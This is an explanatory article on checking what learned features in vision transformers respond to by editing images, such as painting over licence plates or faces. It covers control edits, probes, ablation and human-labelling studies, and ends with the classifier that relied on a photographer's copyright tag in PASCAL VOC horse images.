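# Testing what a learned visual feature encodes by editing the image: licence plates, faces and other identifying marks

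## What a visual feature is and what editing the image can show

A computer vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output, such as the name of an object, a steering angle or a match between two photographs of the same person. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. To understand how the model arrives at its output, researchers pick out units in this internal activity, which they call features, and give each one a short descriptive label such as "wheel" or "smile". They usually base the label on the images to which the feature responds most strongly.

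A feature's label can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. A feature called "car" may respond to the licence plate, and one called "smile" may respond to a particular person who smiles in most of her photographs. This matters in practice when the feature actually responds to an identifying attribute, meaning anything in an image that singles out an individual person, vehicle or source, such as a face, a plate number or a photographer's watermark. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers make an edit to the image, called an input perturbation, such as painting over the plate and leaving the rest of the car unchanged. They then measure how the feature's response changes.

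### From pixels to features

Many current vision models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how they work. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, N is 196. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of D numbers, and the model adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, goes at the start of the sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information among all the positions, and a small network transforms each position separately. A classifier at the end takes the class token as its input. ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, has 12 layers and D = 768,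 so the example image produces 197 vectors of 768 numbers after every layer.

A neuron here is one of the 768 entries in the vector, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given patch. Single neurons make poor units of meaning. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions neurons that fire for both cellphones and rulers. One common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. If so, a concept corresponds to a direction in the 768-dimensional space, which need not line up with any single neuron.

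A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds such directions. Researchers train it on vectors recorded from one layer of the vision model, which itself stays unchanged, and the SAE learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed the widely used TopK version for language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it to images in this form:

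$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

- $x$ is the vector from the vision model, with $d$ numbers (768 in ViT-Base).
- $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector of the same length, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder, is a learned table of $f$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row belongs to one feature and produces one score from $x$.
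- TopK keeps the $k$ largest of the $f$ scores and sets the rest to zero.
- $z$ is the resulting list of $f$ numbers. Its $i$-th entry, $z_i$, is the activation of feature $i$.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder, is a learned table of $d$ rows and $f$ columns. Its $i$-th column, $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$.
- $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$.

Training adjusts the two tables and $b_{\text{pre}}$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i w_i$, where at most $k$ terms of the sum are non-zero. Older SAEs have no fixed $k$. They keep every positive score and add a penalty on the total activation to the training error. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also pushes all activations toward zero.

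The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used the older kind of SAE, with 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* allowed 20 features to be active at a time. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, human raters who did not know which were which found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer examined.

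SAE features are still a constructed description of the model's activity. The same paper accepted SAEs that left up to 15 percent of the variance in the vectors unexplained, and no feature captures that remainder. There is also no single correct dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs while the space they jointly cover stays much the same. So a finding about "the plate feature" applies to one feature in one SAE, and another SAE trained on the same layer may divide the same activity into different features.

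### How features get their labels

To label a feature, a researcher runs a large image collection through the model and the SAE, records the feature's activation on every patch, ranks the images by their highest activation, and looks for what the first ten or twenty have in common. Some displays also mark the patch with the highest activation.

Suppose all of these top-activating images show a car with its plate in view. The labels "car" and "licence plate" fit equally well, and so does "this plate" if the collection holds many photographs of one vehicle. Car and plate occur together, so they are confounded and either could explain the activation. More images from the same collection will not help much, because cars in street photographs nearly always carry plates. Gao and colleagues describe the resulting error in language models, where an explanation can have good recall but poor precision.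 In their example, a feature activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scores well. Labelling a plate feature "car" would be the same kind of error, since the label covers every image that activates the feature and many that would not.

Measuring how alike a feature's top images are does not show which of the three readings is correct either. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a score of this kind. Human judges agreed with the score in 79 percent of comparisons about which of two image sets was more focused on one thing. The best raw neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best units of one SAE type scored between 0.57 and 1.00. But twenty photographs of cars with plates are alike under all three readings, so the score is high whichever reading is true.

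A feature can fire on a licence plate because of something elsewhere in the image, so the location of the activation doesn't establish that it is a plate feature. This can happen because self-attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they call "despair" that peaks on a patch of bare floor in one image. Tracing the activation back to the input leads to spilled pills in another part of the image. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and found this kind of mismatch in about 14 percent of those at layer 22 of their model. By the judgement of three researchers, then, most features fire where their cause is, but a heat map alone can't show which ones.

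Even when we know which pixels activate a feature, it could be responding to any of several properties of those pixels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of features that activate on nearly the same images and regions, where one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. They also tested how well a language model could interpret a feature from its top-activating images. They showed the model these images with the active regions marked, then asked it to pick which of two new images would activate the feature more. To make the test hard, they chose pairs that were similar overall but far apart in activation. Accuracy was between 61.0 and 74.7 percent, depending on the dataset and the vision model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy from 66.3 to 73.0 percent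 on a set of bird photographs.

So comparing high-activation images with low-activation ones gives information that the top images alone lack. Sometimes this comparison is enough to show that a label is wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a feature that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but in a general image collection, the images that activated it most showed lamps. However, low-activation images differ from high-activation ones in many ways at once, while an edit can keep nearly all of those the same.

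### Paired and corrected effects

The method of changing one thing while keeping everything else the same is older than computer vision. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates it with a hiring experiment in which faculty members received identical CVs under the name John or Jennifer and favoured John. Only the name differed, so it must explain the preference.

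For an image $I$, let $a(I)$ be the activation of the feature on that image, for instance the highest $z_i$ over all patches. The paired effect of an edit is the activation on the original minus the activation on the edited image:

$$\Delta = a(I) - a(I_{\text{edit}})$$

A positive value means the edit lowered the activation. Each image is compared with its own edited version, so differences in lighting, angle or background between images cancel out.

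The paired effect mixes two causes, though. Painting over a plate removes the plate, and it also puts a flat grey rectangle with sharp edges into the picture. The model may respond to that edit artefact. A control edit gives an estimate of how much: the researcher makes a change of similar size and kind that leaves the suspected cause untouched, say a grey rectangle of the same dimensions on the bumper. The corrected effect is the paired effect minus the drop that the control edit produced:

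$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = \big(a(I) - a(I_{\text{edit}})\big) - \big(a(I) - a(I_{\text{control}})\big) = a(I_{\text{control}}) - a(I_{\text{edit}})$$

If the activation is 8 on the original image, 2 with the plate painted over and 7 with the bumper painted over, the paired effect is 6 and the corrected effect is 5. The corrected effect is the difference between the activations on the two edited images, so the original activation cancels out. The original activation is still worth reporting because it shows how far the activation drops under the control edit, and a large drop suggests that the feature is sensitive to editing itself.

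The accuracy of the subtraction depends on how closely the artefacts of the two edits match. If inpainting (filling a removed region with plausible image content) leaves a smooth bumper in one place and a smeared one in another, the correction is off by the difference between those artefacts. A careful study therefore adds a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the edit changed what it was meant to change and nothing else. For a plate, the check could test that plate-reading software no longer finds characters and that a car detector still finds the car.

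The TopK step sets a feature's activation to zero when $k$ other features score higher, so an edit that raises other features' scores can zero this one even if its own score has hardly changed. Recording the score before TopK as well makes it possible to detect this. The choice of patches included in $a(I)$ also matters. Han and colleagues found displaced activations, so reading the feature only at the plate's location could miss the plate's effect.

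### Removal and insertion

Painting over the plate is a removal test. If the feature's activation falls, it depended on the plate in this image. An insertion test adds a plate to an image that lacks one. If the activation rises, the plate is enough to excite the feature in that setting. The two tests can disagree, which is also informative.

The "despair" feature fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Removing either one should therefore stop it from firing, and adding only one to an image that contains neither should have no effect. By contrast, if a feature responds to either a licence plate or a maker's badge, removing the plate while the badge is still visible should change little, but pasting a plate into an empty street should activate the feature. A removal test that finds no effect is thus weak evidence that the removed content is irrelevant, since something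 else in the picture may be keeping the feature active.

Han and colleagues ran systematic insertion tests. They started from a blank image, added patches of the original in order of estimated importance, and measured how quickly the activation returned. Patches ranked by their traced contribution to the activation restored it faster than patches ranked by where the feature fired. A few patches on a blank canvas are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the result is stronger evidence about the ranking of patches than about what the feature would do in an ordinary photograph. Pasting the content into a natural scene avoids that problem but introduces seams and wrong lighting, which again require a control edit.

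The choice of edit can make both tests more precise. Removing the plate shows whether the feature encodes the car or the plate, and replacing it with a different plate shows whether the feature encodes licence plates in general or that particular one.

### What excites a feature, what it carries, what the output depends on

Image edits show what excites a feature. Separate tools test what information one can decode from the feature and whether the model's output depends on it, though people often treat the result of an image edit as answering those questions too.

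Researchers decode information from a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's internal activity. For a single feature, Gao and colleagues fit $\sigma(w z_i + b)$, where $z_i$ is the feature's score before TopK, $w$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If this probe accurately predicts whether an image contains a car, the feature carries information about cars. But a feature that responds only to licence plates would easily pass that test too, because plates appear on cars. A probe, like a label, is therefore subject to any confounds in the images it is based on.

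A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a two-line proof. Suppose the internal activity consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the output is the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. Hu and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require.

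Su and Zhang list three reasons a probe can fail: the information is absent, the probe is too weak, or the sample is too small. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractable information as a necessary condition for use, but a failed probe would show that a model doesn't use the information only if the other two causes were ruled out. In Su and Zhang's audit of a drone benchmark, the best correlation was 0.08, and the smallest their test could reliably have detected was 0.599, so the null result rules out very little.

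Whether the output depends on the feature is a matter for feature ablation, which switches the feature off inside the model and leaves the image as it was. Stevens and colleagues compute the SAE's reconstruction, note the error $x - \hat{x}$, change the feature's activation, reconstruct again and add the error back. Setting the activation to zero gives

$$x' = x - z_i w_i$$

so the feature's own contribution disappears and everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place. The remaining layers then run on $x'$. When the researchers suppressed a feature they had labelled "blue feathers", the model's answer for a picture of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

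Editing the image can also show whether the model's prediction depends on the plate, if we measure the prediction instead of the feature's activation. But it doesn't show that this feature is responsible for the dependence. Ablation can show that the prediction depends on the feature, but not what the feature responds to. For example, the switch to Clark's nutcracker is consistent with a feature for "blue feathers" or one for "blue jay wing markings". Hu and colleagues report that when researchers disable parts of a network, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs, so a small ablation effect may understate the feature's normal role.

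To address the gap left by ablation, Gu and colleagues turn the altered activity back into a picture that shows what changes when the feature goes up or down. In one case, this narrowed a vague "pale tail" reading to tail feathers turning bright white. Adding these pictures to the high- and low-activation images improved prediction in seven of eight settings, by less than two points each time. In their consistency check, the response of single patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, so the decoded pictures are more useful for suggesting a label than for confirming one.

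## Naming features by hand and how far the names can be trusted

Most feature labels start with a person looking at pictures. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a group at Yonsei University labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand, 200 per layer in three vision transformers: one trained to classify images (which they call ViT), CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They took several precautions to make the labels reliable, but they tested few of the labels on images made for that purpose.

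### How the 6,600 labels came about

Features in the early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a viewer can't tell from the whole image what the feature picked up. The group therefore showed the patches as well as the images with the highest activation. They also listed class names and the classes toward which the feature pushes the model's output, which helps mostly in the late layers.

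The researchers first checked that SAE features were worth labelling. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from a mixture of SAE features and single neurons. Raters who did not know whether a display showed a feature or a neuron judged whether it was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) with a brief explanation. The researchers rated the displays themselves, but because their familiarity with the field could bias them, they also recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no background in it. Each student worked for about two hours at the minimum wage. Both groups rated SAE features higher than neurons, but ratings dipped in the middle layers, where the raters saw features for things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

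A "yes" here means the rater saw a pattern. Someone looking at twenty cars with visible plates can answer "yes" without deciding whether the pattern is "car" or "plate", so the ratings are weak evidence that the eventual label is right.

The researchers sorted features into eleven categories with written definitions. "Object", for example, covers concrete things such as the sky, a dog or a dog's nose, and "semantic" covers a consistent theme that may be hard to put in one word. Other categories cover features that respond to several unrelated things and features in which nobody found a pattern. The researchers then repeatedly reviewed each other's interpretations and revised them. They do not report how often they disagreed, and they acknowledge that the process is subjective and will miss subtle concepts. No category is for an individual person, vehicle or source, although their examples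 include a feature for watermarks.

### Which labels faced a further test

The curve detectors did. These are early-layer features that the researchers had labelled as responding to curves of a particular orientation. To test the labels, as the appendix to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* explains, they generated synthetic images whose patches contain curves of varying angle and curvature. For each feature $i$ they then plotted a tuning curve:

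$$T_i(\theta) = \max_{I \in S_\theta}\ \max_{p}\ z_i(I, p)$$

Here $S_\theta$ is the set of synthetic images whose curves have angle $\theta$, $p$ runs over the patches of an image, and $z_i(I,p)$ is the feature's activation on that patch. Each curve detector in the second layer of ViT responded to curves at a specific angle, and together the detectors covered every angle.

This works as an insertion test with good controls. A curve at the wrong angle has the same line thickness, contrast and artificial look as one at the right angle, so none of these can explain why the activation peaks where it does. The test confirms which angle excites the feature, but because the images contain only curves, it cannot show whether something else would excite it too.

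For features labelled as position detectors, which fire at a fixed place in the image whatever is there, the researchers used a statistic on the feature's activations instead of making new images:

$$I(\text{act},\text{pos}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[ r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

$T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it is active overall. The score is zero if the feature fires equally often everywhere. They counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05, and report that the choice of threshold hardly matters because position detectors' scores are well separated from those of other features. The test has the advantage of counting all of a feature's activations, including the weak ones, but it does not remove confounds. Sky is nearly always at the top of a photograph,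 so a sky feature would also score above zero. One would have to shift or flip the image to tell whether the feature responds to sky or to the top of the picture.

Feature ablation indirectly tested a few more labels. The researchers took seven object classes that models are known to recognise partly by their surroundings. For each, they switched off one feature that they had labelled as the surroundings, such as "graffiti" for freight cars, "bird feeder" for hummingbirds and "eucalyptus" for koalas. They then measured how well the model could tell images of the real object from images that showed only the surroundings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. If the "graffiti" feature had nothing to do with graffiti or what comes with it, switching it off should not have helped. But the result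 can't show whether the feature responds to graffiti itself or to something that accompanies it. Some of the labels reflect this uncertainty by naming two things, such as "tennis court/player" for the class "racket" and "house/river" for "gondola".

In this work, the researchers used controlled images to check only the labels for curve detectors. For nearly all the other labels, the evidence is that several people looked at the same display and agreed on a name.

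### Predicting a new image, and how people beat chance without understanding

Predicting how a feature will behave on an unseen image is a more demanding test than rating whether a display is interpretable. Borowski and colleagues introduced the usual version of this test in 2021. A participant sees images that activate a unit most and images that activate it least, and then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this design in 2023 to compare nine vision models, with 80 units from each, and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

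Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. They repeated the experiment on two of the nine models but replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network (62 people, 2,480 trials, 95 percent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0), and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials, 51.3 to 55.9).

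Participants can choose the right answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. In one example from Colin and colleagues, the least activating images make it clear that the unit does not respond to corn, so a participant can rule out a new image of corn.

Because elimination helps more with one model than with the other, the raw scores are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues had put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83 against 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline and find the order reversed, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. Suppose that people understand a share $u$ of the units, always answer correctly on those, and do no better than the baseline $b$ on the rest. Then the accuracy is $u + (1-u)b$, which gives

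$$u = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

This comes to 57.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 percent for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. Either correction removes the lead ResNet-50 had in the raw scores.

The same flaw may affect the test by Gu and colleagues, in which a language model predicted activations better when it also saw low-activation images. Some of that gain could come from elimination, although they made elimination harder by pairing new images that resembled each other.

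### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants had no wrong option to rule out. In both, the participant saw a synthetic image generated to excite the feature, nine natural images that activate it strongly, and a heat map for each natural image. The heat maps come from RISE, which repeatedly masks random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the pointing task, the participant clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to appear. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

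The features came from SAEs trained on six vision transformers. For each model, the researchers took the same 559 images and picked the three features that mattered most for the model's prediction on each image, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They recruited about 440 native English speakers online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and completion time.

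They scored a click by how hot the chosen pixel is compared with the rest of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but strictly it is the score for a click on a pixel of average heat. Random clicking would score below 0.5 on an image with one small hot spot.

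They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the point of strongest activation in each of the nine images. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with another feature's images averaged 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
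|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, yet they pointed least accurately to its features and agreed least about what they were. Feeling that one understands a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether one does. The exact ranking is less certain, because DINOv2 is only 0.4 points behind SigLIP on pointing. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, SigLIP came last with 57.8 and DINOv2 second to last with 64.9. The confidence ratings are also close, and six models are too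 few to establish a firm correlation. It is safer to say that people were confident but inaccurate about DINOv2's features than to say that DINOv2 is the worst of the six models.

The best predictor of the pointing score was how concentrated a feature's heat maps were (rank correlation 0.91 across the six models). People do better when a feature depends on one small region than when it depends on areas scattered across the scene.

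Pointing can expose some wrong labels. Someone who thinks a feature means "car" may click on the middle of the car, and will score poorly if the heatmap highlights the plate. But the feature always matters to the model's prediction on the new image, so participants only have to predict where the feature will fire, not whether it will. Someone who thinks a feature responds to licence plates in general will click on the plate and score well, even if the feature responds to only one particular plate and the new image happens to show it.

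The plausibility score has a different weakness. CLIP compares the description with the same images the participant saw. If all nine show a car with a plate, "car" and "licence plate" can both score well, although the crops around the hottest point help the more specific description. Colin and colleagues note that the score does not directly measure whether a description is correct, because there is no reliable way to check a sentence against a feature of the models they studied.

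### Checking features against existing annotations

Some image collections come with human annotations of what each picture contains, so features can be evaluated without recruiting new raters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used CUB, which has photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for features that matched each annotated concept.

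A feature matches a concept if it is active on the images that have the concept and inactive on the others. The measure is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the images that have the concept and activate the feature, $FP$ those that activate the feature but don't have the concept, and $FN$ those that have the concept but don't activate the feature. Since an SAE may split one concept over several features, Klotz and colleagues also match concepts to small groups of features. They pick the best single feature, set aside the images it accounts for, and add the feature that best covers the rest. They stop at three features or when the score no longer improves. A group counts as active if any of its features is active. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did with every type of SAE they tried.

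A feature can match a concept closely while encoding something that merely occurs alongside it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 street photographs contain a car, and 90 of those show its plate. A feature that encodes only plates, and fires on those 90 images and on 5 without a car, matches the concept "car" with an F1 of 180/195, or 0.92. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a real example. In one SAE, the four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball and no "sports ball" annotation.

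They therefore added an editing test. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid to a spotted breast, or removed one kind of object from a scene. For each pair of images, let $m(I)$ be 1 if any feature in the matched group is active and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{m_{\text{add}}(I_{\text{edit}}) - m_{\text{add}}(I)} \;-\; \overline{m_{\text{rem}}(I_{\text{edit}}) - m_{\text{rem}}(I)}$$

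where the bars denote averages over all pairs, $m_{\text{add}}$ refers to the features matched to the attribute that the edit added, and $m_{\text{rem}}$ to those matched to the one it removed. The score is positive if features tend to switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. For scenes, where the edits only removed objects, the first average is set to zero.

An automatic classifier judged 2,504 of the scene edits successful, but human reviewers rejected 903 of these (36.1 percent), mostly because part of the object was still there. In the end, 2,534 of 9,000 generated scene pairs remained, and a person had checked each one. For the birds, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, but people had reviewed only those that the classifier flagged. In a blind recheck of 150 unflagged bird pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7 percent, so perhaps a tenth of the bird edits in use are faulty.

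The editing test and the matching score often disagreed. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs for the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when the researchers matched groups of features and negatively correlated when they matched single ones. A larger dictionary has more features, so it is more likely to contain one that fits the annotations by coincidence. Even an SAE with random weights matched better as its dictionary grew, but its TAPAScore stayed close to zero.

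Klotz and colleagues applied the same check to the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a feature's top images are. Averaged over a whole SAE, the score hardly distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one. They point out that the score was designed for single features, but the result is another reason not to treat similar-looking top images as proof that a label is correct.

To test whether features also respond to edits to other attributes, they counted how often the features matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off. This happened in 12 percent of cases for scenes and 21 percent for birds, which they consider low. Without a control edit, such as repainting an equal area of background, one can't tell how much of this switching comes from the editing itself.

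The editing test also cannot separate things that are removed together. Removing a whole car removes its plate too, so the plate feature from the example above would switch off and seem to confirm the name "car". To tell a plate feature from a car feature, the edit must change only the plate.

### What annotators don't get to see

The displays in these studies show only the images that activate a feature most strongly. An annotator sees nine or twenty images out of perhaps a million and cannot tell what the feature responds to at half strength, or which similar images do not activate it. The Yonsei group found an example of this problem in a feature for L-shaped corners. It fires when the corner falls within one patch but not when the same corner is split across several, which no one could learn from its top-activating patches alone.

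Annotators also tend to resemble each other. The people in the study by Colin and colleagues were all native English speakers, and the Yonsei group's 16 raters were all students. Most people looking at a photograph of a car will think "car" before they think of the plate, the dealer's sticker or the camera that took the picture, but there is no reason to expect a model's features to favour the things people name first.

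A fixed vocabulary narrows the choice further. Klotz and colleagues point out that their method can't match a feature to a concept missing from the annotations. COCO has categories for "person" and "car" but none for a licence plate or a particular face, so a feature for one man's face could at best match "person". They also found two groups of features whose scores suffered because of the annotations. One, for orange plumage, scored lower because the annotations distinguish a bird's upper parts from its underparts. The other, for striped breasts, was penalised for at least one mislabelled image. Free descriptions avoid the fixed list but are harder to score.

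Naming features by hand is also slow. At one minute per feature, a single pass through a dictionary of 24,576 features, the size that Stevens and colleagues used, would take about 410 hours for just one layer of one model. Researchers therefore have to choose between judging many features and collecting many judgements per feature. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that covering more units gave a more stable score for the whole model than judging each unit more carefully. Covering more units suits comparisons between models, but it leaves only about three descriptions per feature in the describing task, which is weak support for any one label.

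For identifying attributes, the most important limit is that annotators may not notice when an individual recurs. If the nine top images show the same smiling woman in different clothes, light and poses, an annotator who doesn't know her may well see nine different women and write "smile". This mistake is much less likely with a celebrity. Recurring plates are even harder to notice, because they are often too small to read. In an image 224 pixels wide, a plate spanning a tenth of the width has about 22 pixels for all its characters, or roughly three each. The Yonsei group's watermark feature suggests that people can spot a mark that looks the same every time. None of the three studies tested whether people notice a recurring face or plate number, so how often they miss one is unknown.

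If the collection records who or what is in each picture, or where the picture came from, a count shows whether one individual dominates the feature's top images, without anyone having to recognise that individual by eye. Many collections have no such records, and a count alone doesn't show that the feature responds to the individual.

### Why agreement between annotators leaves the confound in place

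When several people independently give a feature the same label, their agreement is a reason to trust it if the worry is carelessness, but not if the display fits two explanations. If one annotator in ten misreads a display at random, three who agree are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

Let $D$ be the displayed images, $A$ the answers of all the annotators, and $H_{\text{car}}$ and $H_{\text{plate}}$ the two hypotheses about the feature. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses after seeing everything are

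$$\frac{P(H_{\text{car}} \mid D, A)}{P(H_{\text{plate}} \mid D, A)} = \frac{P(H_{\text{car}})}{P(H_{\text{plate}})} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid H_{\text{car}})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{plate}})} \cdot \frac{P(A \mid D, H_{\text{car}})}{P(A \mid D, H_{\text{plate}})}$$

The last fraction equals 1 because, once the display is fixed, the annotators' answers don't depend on which hypothesis is true. They know nothing about the feature except what the display shows. The middle fraction is close to 1 if every displayed car has a visible plate. The final odds are then about the same as the initial odds, however many people write "car".

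Having a second person check the names has the same problem, because both people look at the same display. Only a change to $D$, such as an image of the car without the plate, can change the odds. Disagreements are still worth recording, since they often mean that a display is ambiguous. If one annotator calls a feature "car" and another calls it "licence plate", that feature is an obvious candidate for testing with an edited image.

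### Labels as hypotheses

Labelling by hand is still useful because it can supply the specific idea about what a feature responds to that an image edit then tests. The Yonsei group could draw curves at different angles because they had noticed, while going through the displays, that certain features seemed to follow curves.

People also think of concepts that a fixed list would not contain, such as the space between two objects. The Yonsei group makes this argument against automatic labelling methods that rely on a list of concepts prepared in advance or on what CLIP can represent. Human guesses are also often good. In the pointing task, the median score was above 70 for all six models, so a label based on careful looking is a much better starting point than a random one.

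A label is easier to test if the annotator also writes down the strongest alternative and an edit that would affect the activation differently depending on which label is right. A name like "tennis court/player" already includes the alternative but not the edit. An editor could remove the player and keep the court. If the activation falls after that edit but holds steady when the editor instead repaints a similar area of the stands, the feature depends on the player in that image.

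## The photographer's tag on horse pictures

In a well-known case, an image classifier relied on an identifying mark in photographs of horses, a small copyright tag near the bottom edge. The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images covering 20 object classes, which researchers used for years to compare classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) tested two classifiers on this collection: a deep neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier.

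The Fisher vector classifier describes the local texture at many points of a greyscale copy of the image, then summarises these descriptions for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. For each class, a linear classifier turns the summary into a score, and a positive score predicts that the class is present. There is no SAE feature to measure here, so the experiments measure how an edit changes this score. The same reasoning applies to a feature's activation.

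### How heat maps led to the tag

Bach and colleagues wanted to know how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the score $f(x)$ for an image $x$ among its pixels, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \sum_p R_p$$

The method works backwards from the output. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$, it receives the same proportion of that unit's relevance $R_j$:

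$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero. To check the resulting heat maps, Bach and colleagues replaced image regions with random content, starting with the hottest. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

On a picture of a horse, the deep network's heat map highlighted the animal. The Fisher vector classifier's heat map put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, on the copyright tag. The average heat map over many horse images also showed high relevance in that corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, reports that about 20 percent of the horse images carry such a tag. The tagged images come from one online collection of horse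 pictures. As far as the researchers know, nobody had noticed the tags before, perhaps because people checking the pictures focus on the horses.

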